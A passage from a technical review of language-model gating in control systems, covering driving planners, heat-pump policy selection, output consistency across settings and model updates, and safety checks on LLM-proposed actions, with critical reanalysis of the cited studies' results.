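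In that stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the gate for improvements in the driving score and penalized it for each query. The standard penalty was 0.001, or 0.1 points on the 100-point scale, so querying on all 150 frames would subtract 15 points before discounting later rewards. Reusing or ignoring guidance carried no penalty.

| Price per query, in points | Share of frames with a query | Score |
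|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 67.25 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 67.28 |
| 0.15 | 18% | 66.90 |
| 0.20 | 12% | 65.61 |

Doubling the query penalty from its lowest setting cut queries by nearly two-thirds without lowering the score. Even at the highest penalty, the gate did slightly better than querying at every frame.

### Whether the timing mattered

The standard gate queried Llama on about 19% of frames and scored 2.28 points higher than AsyncDriver. Unlike most studies in earlier sections, this one includes a random gate that queries, reuses or ignores the language model in the same proportions as the trained gate.

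| Policy on Hard20 | Score |
|---|---|
| Never use the language model | 62.05 |
| Random choices in the gate's proportions | 62.79 |
| Query once, then reuse | 63.71 |
| Query every 5 frames | 64.27 |
| Query every frame | 65.00 |
| Gate with supervised training only | 66.21 |
| Gate that can't ignore guidance | 66.71 |
| Full gate | 67.28 |

The full gate scored 4.5 points higher than the random one and 3.0 points higher than the 5-frame schedule, with about as many queries. This is much better evidence that the timing of queries matters than the results from the BabyAI gate. On Val14, a larger set of scenes, the gate also scored higher than constant querying, at 77.78 versus 75.41.

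The smaller differences in the table are less certain. The option to ignore guidance added 0.57 points, less than the gain from two scenes going from zero to perfect scores. Ang and colleagues averaged the gate's results over three training runs but report no margins of error.

Three scene types accounted for 83% of the improvement over AsyncDriver, counting each type equally: changing lanes (4.8 points), starting straight ahead at traffic lights (8.1) and driving through pick-up and drop-off zones (10.5). The other 11 types improved by an average of 0.4 points. Each type has about 20 scenes, so one or two scenes could account for each of the three large gains.

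The search over fixed schedules shows the same pattern. The best interval ranged from every frame for two scene types to every 50 frames for another, and never querying was best for scenes with high sideways acceleration. Ang and colleagues take this variety as a reason for a gate that adapts at every frame, but most of it may be chance. In 11 of the 14 types, the best schedule beat constant querying by less than a point, including by only 0.13 in the type where never querying was best. The margin was larger in the other three types, which are also those in which the gate gained most.

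A lookup table with the best interval for each scene type would score about 66.6. This figure is optimistic because the intervals are chosen using the test scenes, but it suggests that a much simpler gate could achieve a good part of the improvement if it could recognise the scene type.

The result for never querying is also doubtful. Ang and colleagues treat ignoring Llama as equivalent to running GameFormer alone throughout, but GameFormer scored 49.03 on the scenes with high sideways acceleration, while their never-query schedule scored 63.02. At traffic lights, GameFormer scored 77.24, above the best schedule (70.99) and the trained gate (73.00). If the two are the same, never querying was best in four scene types rather than one, and high sideways acceleration was not among the four. The never-query runs may have used the copy of GameFormer that had trained alongside Llama, which could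 explain the discrepancy.

### Whether the car was safer

The parts of the score that concern safety changed less than the total. Higher is better in every column.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Safe time to collision | Stayed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer alone | 86.02 | 74.55 | 93.54 |
| AsyncDriver, querying every frame | 85.13 | 73.48 | 94.62 |
| AsyncDriver with the gate | 86.99 | 75.93 | 96.40 |
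| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 87.81 | 73.47 | 95.69 |

Querying the language model at every frame made the collision result slightly worse than using GameFormer alone. With the gate, the result was better than GameFormer alone, but only by the equivalent of fewer than three scenes. The gain in staying on the road was equivalent to about eight scenes. The rule-based planner had the best collision result, even though Chen and colleagues had picked the scenes because that planner did badly on them.

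Ang and colleagues' comparison leaves out a version of AsyncDriver that scored 67.48, slightly more than the gated version. Chen and colleagues created it by adding PDM's method of scoring candidate paths, and it still queried the language model at every frame. The comparison includes a score of 66.66 for VLMPlanner, another fast–slow system, but that score comes from a different test, in which the planner produced one path at the start and followed it for 8 seconds.

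On NAVSIM, the gate's other benchmark, the planner also produces a single path, 4 seconds long, and the other traffic doesn't react to it. The gate only chose between a fast planner without a language model and a slower one built around InternVL-2B. It sent about 40% of scenes to the slower planner. The gated pair scored 91.4, compared with 90.8 for the slower planner alone, and cut average computing time from about 350 to 270 milliseconds. On a harder version of the benchmark, the fast planner outscored the slower one, 27.1 to 26.2, but the gated pair did better than either, at 28.0.

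### Stale guidance

On Hard20, the gate cut the average computing time per frame by 60%, from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds. That is still more than three times the simulator's 0.1-second frame. The timings for querying every frame and every fifth frame imply that the fast planner takes about 0.2 seconds and Llama another 0.6. Even the fast planner alone would be too slow for 10 frames a second on the Nvidia A30 graphics card used in the test.

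*Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) defines the lag of guidance as *t* − *t′*, where *t′* is the time of the observation the language model started from and *t* is the time the planner uses the result. The lag includes computing time and any time spent reusing an answer. If Llama takes 0.6 seconds and the planner uses each answer for five frames, the guidance is between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds old. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car has moved 8 to 14 metres since the observation.

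Some guidance stays useful for much longer than that. Querying the language model only once, at the start of a scene, still beat GameFormer by 1.7 points, probably because a route instruction such as "turn left" stays valid for many seconds. Guidance about a pedestrian stepping off the kerb would go out of date sooner.

To test how late answers affect driving, Ang and colleagues delayed the effect of every query by three frames, and the score fell only from 67.28 to 66.76. They chose three because the fast planner can run about three times while Llama runs once. But three frames are 0.3 seconds of simulated time, half of what Llama seems to need on that card. A six-frame delay would be a fairer test, though newer hardware would shorten the real delay.

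### Other triggers

AsyncDriver queries the language model at a fixed interval. This schedule needs no training and makes the computing load predictable, but the controller may query during an empty stretch of road and then reuse old guidance when a car cuts in.

*VLMPlanner* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set the interval between queries by the difficulty of the scene. Gemini graded about 7,500 sets of camera images on a five-level scale, and a small network learned to predict the grade. In one setting, the planner queried the model every 10 frames in the hardest scenes and every 90 in the easiest. A rule-based version used the number of nearby road users, the car's speed and the distance to the next junction.

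Neither version beat constant querying, which scored 76.54. The learned gate came closest, scoring 76.50 with an average of 29 frames between queries. GameFormer alone scored 76.22, so constant querying added only 0.32 points, and four of the six gate settings scored below GameFormer. The test was open-loop: it compared planned paths with recorded driving, so the planner's choices had no effect on the traffic. These results fit the objection that difficulty is not the same as usefulness, but all the scores lie within 0.54 points of each other, a range too small to establish it.

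In the 2024 version of *FASIONAD* (Qian, Ma and colleagues), a fast planner predicts a reward for each candidate path, based on safety, comfort and efficiency. The car uses the planner's path if the predicted reward is high and its uncertainty is low, and otherwise consults a vision-language model. Checking the reward as well as the uncertainty is a sensible precaution, because the planner may predict with low uncertainty that all its paths are bad. This doesn't help if the predicted reward is wrong but has low uncertainty.

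The follow-up paper, *FASIONAD++* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2025), compares this trigger with running the slow model on its own schedule. The uncertainty trigger reduced use of the slow model from 23.1% to 8.7%. The collision rate stayed at 0.18%, and the average path error rose from 0.66 to 0.69 metres. This test was also open-loop, so a "collision" means the planned path crossed the recorded position of another road user. The trigger saved computation but didn't make the paths safer. It is also unclear how much the slow model reduced collisions, because the collision rate for the fast planner alone is 0.43% in the 2024 paper and 0.25% in the 2025 paper's results table.

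AdaDrive, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), learns when help is useful by planning every training frame twice, with and without a language model. Let *g* be the reduction in error that the language model brings. The training charges the gate an extra penalty of max(*d* − *g*, 0) for using the language model, with *d* set to 0.3. Using it is therefore worthwhile when

$$g > \max(d-g,\,0), \quad\text{which means}\quad g > d/2.$$

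The paper describes *d* as the required improvement, but by its own formula the gate should switch on at half of that, or 0.15.

In a closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect what happens next, AdaDrive drove about as well using its language model on 28% of frames as it did using it on every frame. It scored 5.6% higher than a fixed schedule with a similar number of calls. On short routes, adding the language model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, raised the driving score from 71.9 to 80.9 and the infraction score, where 1 means no violations, from 0.84 to 0.90. But the cars in this benchmark follow written directions, and the gate called the model mostly at turns and junctions, so TinyLlama may have helped by interpreting the directions rather than by recognising danger.

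AdaDrive's training target also scores each frame separately, by how closely the path matches an expert's. ASSCG's reward covers the whole episode, so it can penalise a path that looks reasonable now but leads to a crash 3 seconds later. However, AdaDrive scales the guidance by the gate's confidence instead of turning it fully on or off. This scaling accounted for 3.0 of the 9.0 points on the same short routes, and it should also soften sudden changes.

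### Chattering

A gate that decides ten times a second can reverse its decision just as often. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) warns that such rapid switching, called chattering, can be hard on actuators. Alternating between two plans that pass an obstacle on opposite sides could also steer a car into the obstacle, as averaging the plans could.

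Chattering usually starts when a signal hovers around a threshold. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. Another is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the controller in each mode for at least a set number of steps. In the invented trace below, the signal is the planner's uncertainty, and 1 means the car uses the language model's guidance.

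| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| One threshold, 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On at 0.50, off below 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.50, at least 4 frames in each mode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

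The single threshold causes six switches in one second, and each remedy reduces that to two. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) found the same effect in a simulation with a learned controller and a safe fallback. With a dwell time of one step, the system oscillated around the threshold, but with 30 steps it switched to the fallback once and settled.

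Dwell time can also protect stability, because switching too quickly between two stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. Suppose that under either controller, a disturbance shrinks to at most *κρ*ˢ of its original size after *s* steps, where *κ* ≥ 1 allows for a temporary increase and *ρ* < 1 is the rate of decay. If every switch restarts this process, the disturbance is sure to shrink between switches only if *κρ*^τ < 1, which gives the condition in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026):

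$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With *κ* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.9, the dwell time *τ* must be at least 7 steps, or 0.7 seconds at 10 frames a second.

In traffic, a fixed dwell time could force the car to keep following harmful guidance for 0.7 seconds. A one-sided rule, which delays switching in only one direction, avoids this. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a risk-reducing controller can take over at once, but the learned controller regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for a set time. A driving gate could likewise drop the language model's guidance immediately and wait before using it again. This works only if the fast planner is safer than the guidance at that moment, which a language-model gate can't assume.

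None of the driving studies directly measures how often the gate switches modes. The full title of *ASSCG* includes the phrase "just-right gating over chattering", but Ang and colleagues report how often the gate queries and ignores Llama, not how often it switches. The gate ignored guidance on 12% of frames, all within 45% of the episodes, or about 40 frames per affected episode. Those 40 frames could be one 4-second block, with at most two switches, or 40 separate frames, with up to 80 switches.

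The comfort score, which penalises jerky driving, rose from 83.15 to 86.66 with the gate, so serious chattering seems unlikely. The random gate would have turned guidance on or off about 29 times per episode, and it scored 1.5 points less than the regular 5-frame schedule despite making about as many queries. Rapid switching may have caused some of that loss, but the random gate also ignored guidance when it would have helped.

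The trained gate has no hysteresis or dwell time, and the penalty for each query doesn't discourage it from alternating between reusing and ignoring the same guidance. Ang and colleagues could count the switches in their existing logs, and adding a small penalty for each change of mode would show whether fewer switches improve the driving.

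## Heat pumps: how consistent a language model is as selector among policies

Demirel and colleagues built a heat-pump controller at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which a language model is the gate, choosing among four learned policies. The stakes are low, since a bad choice only leaves a simulated house a little too cold or its electricity bill a little too high. But the study measures how the language model's decisions depend on its settings and how often its replies are unusable, which few studies of gating do.

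### Four policies and one selector

At each 5-minute step, the reward combines comfort and cost:

$$R = w_1\,e^{-|T-T_{\text{set}}|} - w_2\,\frac{p\,|a|}{p_{\max}},$$

where *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*ₛₑₜ is the target, *p* is the electricity price and *a* is the heat pump's setting, from −1 (full cooling) to 1 (full heating). The researchers trained one policy with PPO and three with other standard algorithms (SAC, DDPG and A2C), for a million steps each.

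At every step, the prompt lists the four policies' proposals, the reward each would earn over the next step, the indoor temperature, and forecasts of prices and target temperatures. The language model picks one policy in guided mode and assigns weights for blending two in weighted mode. After two invalid replies, the system falls back on PPO. Blending is safer here than in steering because any setting between two harmless ones is also harmless.

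The intervention rate is therefore 100%. The prompt doesn't include the previous choice, so nothing discourages the model from switching policies every 5 minutes.

### How one prompt produces different decisions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random using these probabilities. The temperature *τ* changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes it. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a limit.

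Suppose a model gives PPO a probability of 62%, SAC 30%, A2C 6% and DDPG 2%. The last column shows how often two calls with the same prompt would pick the same policy.

| Setting | PPO | SAC | A2C | DDPG | Two calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.1% | 68% |
| Temperature 1 | 62% | 30% | 6% | 2% | 48% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 57% | 31% | 8% | 3% | 43% |
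| Temperature 1, nucleus limit 0.90 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

The software samples the reply's brackets and quotation marks in the same way. If each of 20 tokens has a 0.2% chance of being stray, about 4% of replies will be malformed.

### What the settings changed

Demirel and colleagues ran Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in both modes at all 77 combinations of seven temperatures (0 to 1.2) and eleven nucleus limits (0.90 to 1.00), simulating five days per combination. In guided mode, Mistral's average daily reward stayed between 209.8 and 214.1. Llama's was lowest, about 198 to 200, at low temperatures, where its choices were most repeatable, and was at least 204 at temperatures of 0.6 and above.

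Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Rewards varied from day to day with a standard deviation of around 20, so a five-day average has a standard error of about 9, twice Mistral's whole range. Using the same five days for every setting would make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't specify whether the days were the same. In a later ten-day run at a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus limit of 0.94, Mistral scored 208.4, lower than at any of the 77 settings, so the choice of days evidently mattered at least as much as the choice of settings.

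They compared all four language models in the same setting over ten days. The table gives the average daily reward and its standard deviation.

| Controller | Guided mode | Weighted mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 ± 16.5 | 228.9 ± 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 ± 17.0 | 224.9 ± 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 208.4 ± 23.6 | 216.0 ± 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204.5 ± 18.3 | 206.4 ± 18.3 |

PPO alone was the best single policy, scoring 221.4 ± 18.5, and the other three scored between 182.7 and 198.1. GPT-4.1 in guided mode beat PPO by 5.1%, which is unlikely to be luck. The gain on matched days averaged 11.4 points (95% interval 5.4 to 18.4), and the reported p-value of 0.0019 is about the smallest possible for this kind of test with ten pairs, which suggests that GPT-4.1 scored higher than PPO on all ten days. The paper's claim that both modes consistently beat the single policies is true only of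 GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, and the house would have done better with PPO alone than with Mistral or Llama as selector.

The gain is small in physical terms. If the whole reward came from comfort, with a weight of 1, PPO's score would correspond to an average error of about 0.26 °C and GPT-4.1's to about 0.21 °C. The results don't separate comfort from electricity cost, so any saving on electricity is unknown. GPT-4.1's fees come to $0.55 a day, or about $200 a year, and DeepSeek-Chat's to about $16 a year. Delay hardly matters because the slowest model averaged 3.3 seconds per decision and the controller has 5 minutes.

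### Picking the highest number

The prompt lists the reward that each proposal would earn next and instructs the model to decide using only the figures provided. One line of code could do the same by executing the proposal with the highest listed reward. Demirel and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their result doesn't show that the gain needed a language model.

The rule might do worse than GPT-4.1 because it accounts for only one step at a time. Heating the house while electricity is cheap lowers the reward now but raises it later, and GPT-4.1 had the price forecast. The rule's performance also depends on how the software calculates the listed rewards. If the software uses the temperature before the action, all four proposals get the same comfort score, and the rule would always choose the one that uses the least power. The prompt gives each proposal its own comfort figure, which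 suggests that the software uses a predicted temperature after the action. In that case, much of GPT-4.1's advantage could come from comparing four numbers correctly.

The researchers saved every prompt and reply, so they could count how often GPT-4.1 chose the highest number without calling the model again. A random selector would be a useful baseline. The four policies' scores average 199.6, about what Llama achieved in guided mode at low temperatures, so Llama's choices may have been no better than chance. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a similar task, controlling a heater and a fan in a box. The smaller models often misjudged what the heater and fan would do, while Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o followed the target temperature accurately.

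The experiments also leave out conventional controllers. The language-model study's diagram includes model predictive control, which can plan around price forecasts directly, but the experiments use only the four learned policies. *Advanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control in Residential Buildings*, by Demirel, Ekin and colleagues, had already compared eight control strategies in the same simulator.

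*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) compared a language model with simple rules in a simulated population, where a controller adjusted a programme of visits to reduce loneliness. Formulas that changed each parameter by at most 0.05 at a time did 11.7% better than a language model setting the same parameters. The language model did slightly worse than leaving the parameters fixed, which the paper attributes to its unlimited step size and its inconsistent decisions in similar states. The test used only four random seeds.

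### Valid format

Demirel and colleagues measured only one kind of consistency in the selector, whether its replies are always valid. They did not measure whether it gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated, keeps its answer when the prompt changes slightly, or behaves the same after the provider updates the model.

Mistral was reliable. At most 2.15% of its replies were invalid, and the system fell back to PPO on at most 0.28% of steps. Llama's worst result was in weighted mode at a temperature of 1.2 with no nucleus limit, where 5.97% of replies were invalid and the system fell back to PPO on 9.31% of steps.

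Those last two figures can't both be right under the paper's definitions. A fallback requires two invalid replies in a row, so if 9.31% of steps fell back, at least 17% of replies were invalid. At a temperature of 0.6, Llama returned no invalid replies, but PPO still took over on 7 to 8% of steps. The most likely explanation is that many replies were readable but broke another rule, such as by giving weights that didn't add up to 1. A count of malformed replies would miss these failures. The failures may have raised Llama's score, because PPO was the better controller.

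Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a valid reply, since the most likely reply can be invalid. It also makes retrying less useful, because the same prompt will usually produce the same mistake. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two language-model controllers for office heating and cooling at temperature 0, and the software still fell back on fixed rules at about 1 step in 1,300 with one and 1 in 850 with the other.

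### The same answer on repetition

The standard deviations in the heat-pump results don't measure repeatability, because each of the ten days had different random conditions. Measuring it would require running the same day several times.

Bhatt and colleagues ran one simulated week in Arizona five times with each of two controllers, ThermoLLM and an earlier design called DARLIN. Both used the same language model with the same settings. Energy use was 304.8 ± 0.3 kilowatt-hours with ThermoLLM and 335.0 ± 35.6 with DARLIN. DARLIN's spread is larger than the difference between the two averages, so either controller could have used less energy in a single run of each. DARLIN has the model summarise research papers before each decision, and Bhatt and colleagues attribute the spread to changes in those summaries. ThermoLLM's prompt always has the same structure. Repeatability therefore depends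 on the rest of the controller as well as on the model and its sampling temperature.

Even an identical prompt can get different answers at temperature 0, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Servers for hosted models process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the results vary with the batch size (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025). When two policies are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. A different choice then changes the room temperature and therefore every later prompt.

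Operators who run a model themselves can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives identical results regardless of batch size but runs about 34% slower on average. It also works above temperature 0 if the random seed is fixed.

A language model's consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same web-research and customer-service tasks five times each, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, so four successes in five score 0.36. Scores were low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025),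 by contrast, models' economic decisions, such as how much stock to order, correlated above 0.99 across three runs. Choosing a heating policy from a table of numbers seems closer to ordering stock than to browsing the web, but nobody has measured how consistently models do it.

### The same answer to a reworded prompt

Temperature 0 can make a selector more sensitive to wording. Suppose a prompt gives PPO a 51% probability and SAC 49%, and rewording it reverses those probabilities. At temperature 1, the model then picks PPO slightly less often, but at temperature 0 it switches from always picking PPO to always picking SAC.

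The order of the options can matter as well as the wording. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes, shuffling the answers between rounds. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of questions correctly in a single round, but only 66.1% correctly in every round. Some of that drop may come from repeating the questions rather than shuffling the answers. The heat-pump prompt lists PPO first among the allowed answers, and PPO is also the best policy, so a model that always picked the first option would seem to choose well. GPT-4.1 beat PPO, so it can't have done only that, but shuffling the list would be an easy way to check whether the order affected its choices.

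*ICR-Drive* (2026) measured how rewording written directions affects systems that follow them in closed-loop driving. Paraphrasing lowered the score of one system, LMDrive, by 14.9 points on one set of short routes and raised it by 5.1 on another. Rabanser and colleagues also found that sensitivity to paraphrase varied a lot between models, and that the latest ones were modestly better.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in how often four models made each choice across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a painting out of the rain first. Individual answers could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out, which matters because a controller has to act on individual answers.

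### The same behaviour after an update

Demirel and colleagues warn that the performance of commercial models, including both that beat PPO, changes over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. They point out that temperature 0 or a fixed seed reduces variation only while the provider keeps serving the same version.

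Demirel and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4.1, which should stay fixed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested that version in September 2025 and again a year later with identical prompts, 5,400 in all, asking whether to invest in a start-up. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about four-fifths as large the second time. Facchini can't identify the cause, and the 2025 run didn't record which version the server reported using. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar change in a Claude model that Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of its bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single average could have hidden the change.

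An update can also break the model's output format. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that newer Claude models sometimes wrapped their output in extra data or returned empty objects where earlier ones had not. In the heat-pump controller, a change like that could make every reply invalid. PPO would then control the heat pump full time, which is safe, but the owner would keep paying for a model whose replies were never used. An alarm on the fallback rate would detect this.

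Detecting a change in a model's judgement requires regularly sending it the same test prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested this with hourly checks on a deliberately altered model. The first check after each change detected it, except for a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect.

Running a fixed copy of the model avoids updates, but the only two models tested that are small enough for a modest local server, Mistral and Llama, were also the only two that did worse than PPO. Newer open models may well do better, which could be checked by testing them on the same ten simulated days.

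## Testing a language model's action before it is executed

The heat-pump software checked that the language model's reply was in the right format, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain a bad action. Some designers therefore test the action itself, either before a machine carries it out or before a policy learns from it.

### SARAD: a small model checks a larger one

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help train a driving policy on a simulated four-lane highway with nine other vehicles. The policy is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. SARAD replaces the DQN's random exploratory actions with ones from the language model Qwen-Plus, which receives a description of the traffic along with similar scenes from a database of past driving. A second network, the discriminator,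 adds a bonus to the reward when the policy acts as the language model would. The share of exploratory steps falls to 5% during training, so the policy ends up making almost all the decisions.

Before the car executes an action from Qwen-Plus, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B estimates the risk of a collision. If the risk exceeds a threshold, fixed rules take over and make the car brake hard, stay in its lane or restore a minimum distance.

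Wu and colleagues fine-tuned this predictor on 40,000 examples, half from the three frames before a crash and half from moments with no collision risk. Every action in those three frames counts as dangerous, even braking that came too late. The predictor can therefore score well by detecting that a crash is close, without learning which action would avoid it. Wu and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

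A monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash may react too late. In simulated driving tests, Pandya and colleagues trained such a monitor and paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. The pair did little better than the unguarded driver because recovery was often impossible by the time the monitor intervened. Their ReGuard monitor, which learned from what happened later in each run, did much better, but it still allowed 44% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

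The SARAD results don't include a collision rate. They give the average length of an episode, which ends at a crash or after 40 seconds of driving. These figures cover the later part of training:

| Version | Check on the language model's actions | Episode length | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | No language model | 23.25 s | 0.9417 |
| Language-model exploration | Decision trees with logistic regression | 24.38 s | 0.9501 |
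| With the discriminator | Same | 24.41 s | 0.9475 |
| With the database | Same | 24.39 s | 0.9485 |
| Full SARAD | Qwen3-0.6B | 24.88 s | 0.9479 |

The average episode length sets a minimum for the collision rate. With an average of 24.88 seconds, at least 38% of episodes must have ended in a crash, even if every crash happened at the first instant. For the DQN alone, the minimum is 42%. The true rates must be higher because no crash happens instantly.

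No version keeps the language model and removes the predictor, so the predictor's contribution is unknown. Replacing the decision trees with Qwen3-0.6B added half a second, but the results have no margins of error, so this could be chance. The simplest version with a language model already achieved about 70% of the total gain.

As Wu and colleagues describe the method, the predictor checks only the language model's actions. The policy chooses about 95% of actions by late training, and these are executed without a check.

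### When caution passes for safety

A car can also make an episode last longer by driving slowly. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward*, used the same simulator to compare DQN policies with two language models that drove alone. Each controller drove 100 episodes. The speed score is 0 at an average of 20 metres per second and 1 at 30. These are the results on the version of the highway called highway-fast:

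| Controller | Episodes without a collision | Speed score | Average speed | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 training steps | 64% | 0.74 | 27.4 m/s | 7.68 |
| DQN, 50,000 training steps | 79% | 0.64 | 26.4 m/s | 3.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 22.6 m/s | 0.03 |
| Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 20.5 m/s | 0 |

Gemma had the fewest collisions, but it never changed lanes and stayed close to the lowest speed the simulator allows. The other cars start well ahead and pull away from a slow car, so it soon has almost no traffic near it. On a real motorway, faster traffic would keep coming up from behind.

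Gemma drove only 22% slower than the better DQN but had 71% fewer collisions, and much of that difference probably came from meeting fewer vehicles. Collisions per vehicle encountered would therefore be a fairer measure than collisions per kilometre, which would not correct for this. A rule that always slows down would also be a useful baseline. If it too avoided collisions in about 94% of episodes, Gemma's result would not be evidence of good judgement.

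Anvar and colleagues attribute the slow driving to a bias in small language models, because the prompt's target speed was about 30 metres per second when safe. But the prompt also put safety first and allowed slowing down whenever the model was unsure, which may have caused some of the caution. The prompt can't explain all of it, because both models braked in one test scene where the prompt recommended changing lanes. In that scene, the car was 1 second from a collision in its own lane and 4 seconds from one in the lane to the right.

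The models were more useful during training. When Qwen scored the DQN's actions during 20,000 steps of training, the resulting policy avoided collisions in 96% of episodes at a speed score of 0.43. It outperformed Gemma on both measures and drove without a language model. With 50,000 steps, however, collision avoidance fell to 89% and the speed score to 0.26.

### Exact probabilities from a model checker

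Testing by simulation estimates a failure rate from a sample of runs. Model checking instead calculates it from a complete description of the system, which lists every state, the actions available there and the probability of each next state. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the probability *x* of eventually reaching a failure satisfies

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, x_{s'},$$

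where *π*(*s*) is the policy's action in state *s*. The value is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state from which failure is impossible. The model checker solves these equations for all states together.

Suppose a cleaning robot in state A finishes its work half the time and otherwise reaches state B, where its battery is low. In B, the policy sends the robot to another room, and it runs out of energy with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns to A. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the probabilities that the robot eventually runs out of energy from A and from B. Then *x*_A = 0.5*x*_B and *x*_B = 0.4 + 0.6*x*_A, so the probability of failure from A is 29%. If the robot charges in B instead, and this cuts the 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of failure from A falls to 9%.

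Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, tested a language model's corrections to the DQN policy of a simulated cleaning robot. They analyzed the policy with the model checker Storm and extracted the states in which its action led directly to a safety violation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task, the state and the action, and it explained the mistake and proposed another action. Storm then recalculated the probability of failure with the new actions. For comparison, the researchers also tried the policy's second choice in each of those states.

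| Failure | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo, task described in words | GPT-4 Turbo, task described in code | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

GPT-4 Turbo, given a description of the task in words, did better than the second choice on energy failures and equally well on the other three. Gross and Spieker reviewed its first 44 explanations for the energy failures and judged about three-quarters correct, meaning both the explanation and the proposed action were sensible. A description written specifically for the energy problem reduced the probability of an energy failure to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general description.

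The recalculation also showed that, with the task described in code, GPT-4 Turbo's repair more than doubled the probability of idling wrongly. An engineer could discard those changes before the robot ran, so a bad suggestion would do very little harm.

This check covers only the system as described, and a real robot's battery may behave differently. The description also has to be small enough to analyse in full. The repairs change only the last action before a violation, which may be too late for a robot with an almost empty battery.

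The result also depends on which failure the engineer asks about. An episode in this simulation ends if the robot cleans a room that is already clean, so a pointless action could prevent the robot from running out of energy by ending the episode first. Gross and Spieker don't report the reward after the repairs, which would help show whether the robot still did its job.

A system small enough for this check may not need a language model to find the repair. Replacing the policy's action in the equation with the best available one gives the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve:

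$$x^*_s = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x^*_{s'}.$$

The minimising action is usually the repair, though ties can need care. GPT-4 Turbo would then contribute only the explanation, which may still help an engineer. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the best achievable probabilities as the standard for judging policies written by language models. Model checking can also test a language model that acts as the policy, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates for models that decide from the current state alone.

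### Grid switching: the simulator checks training data

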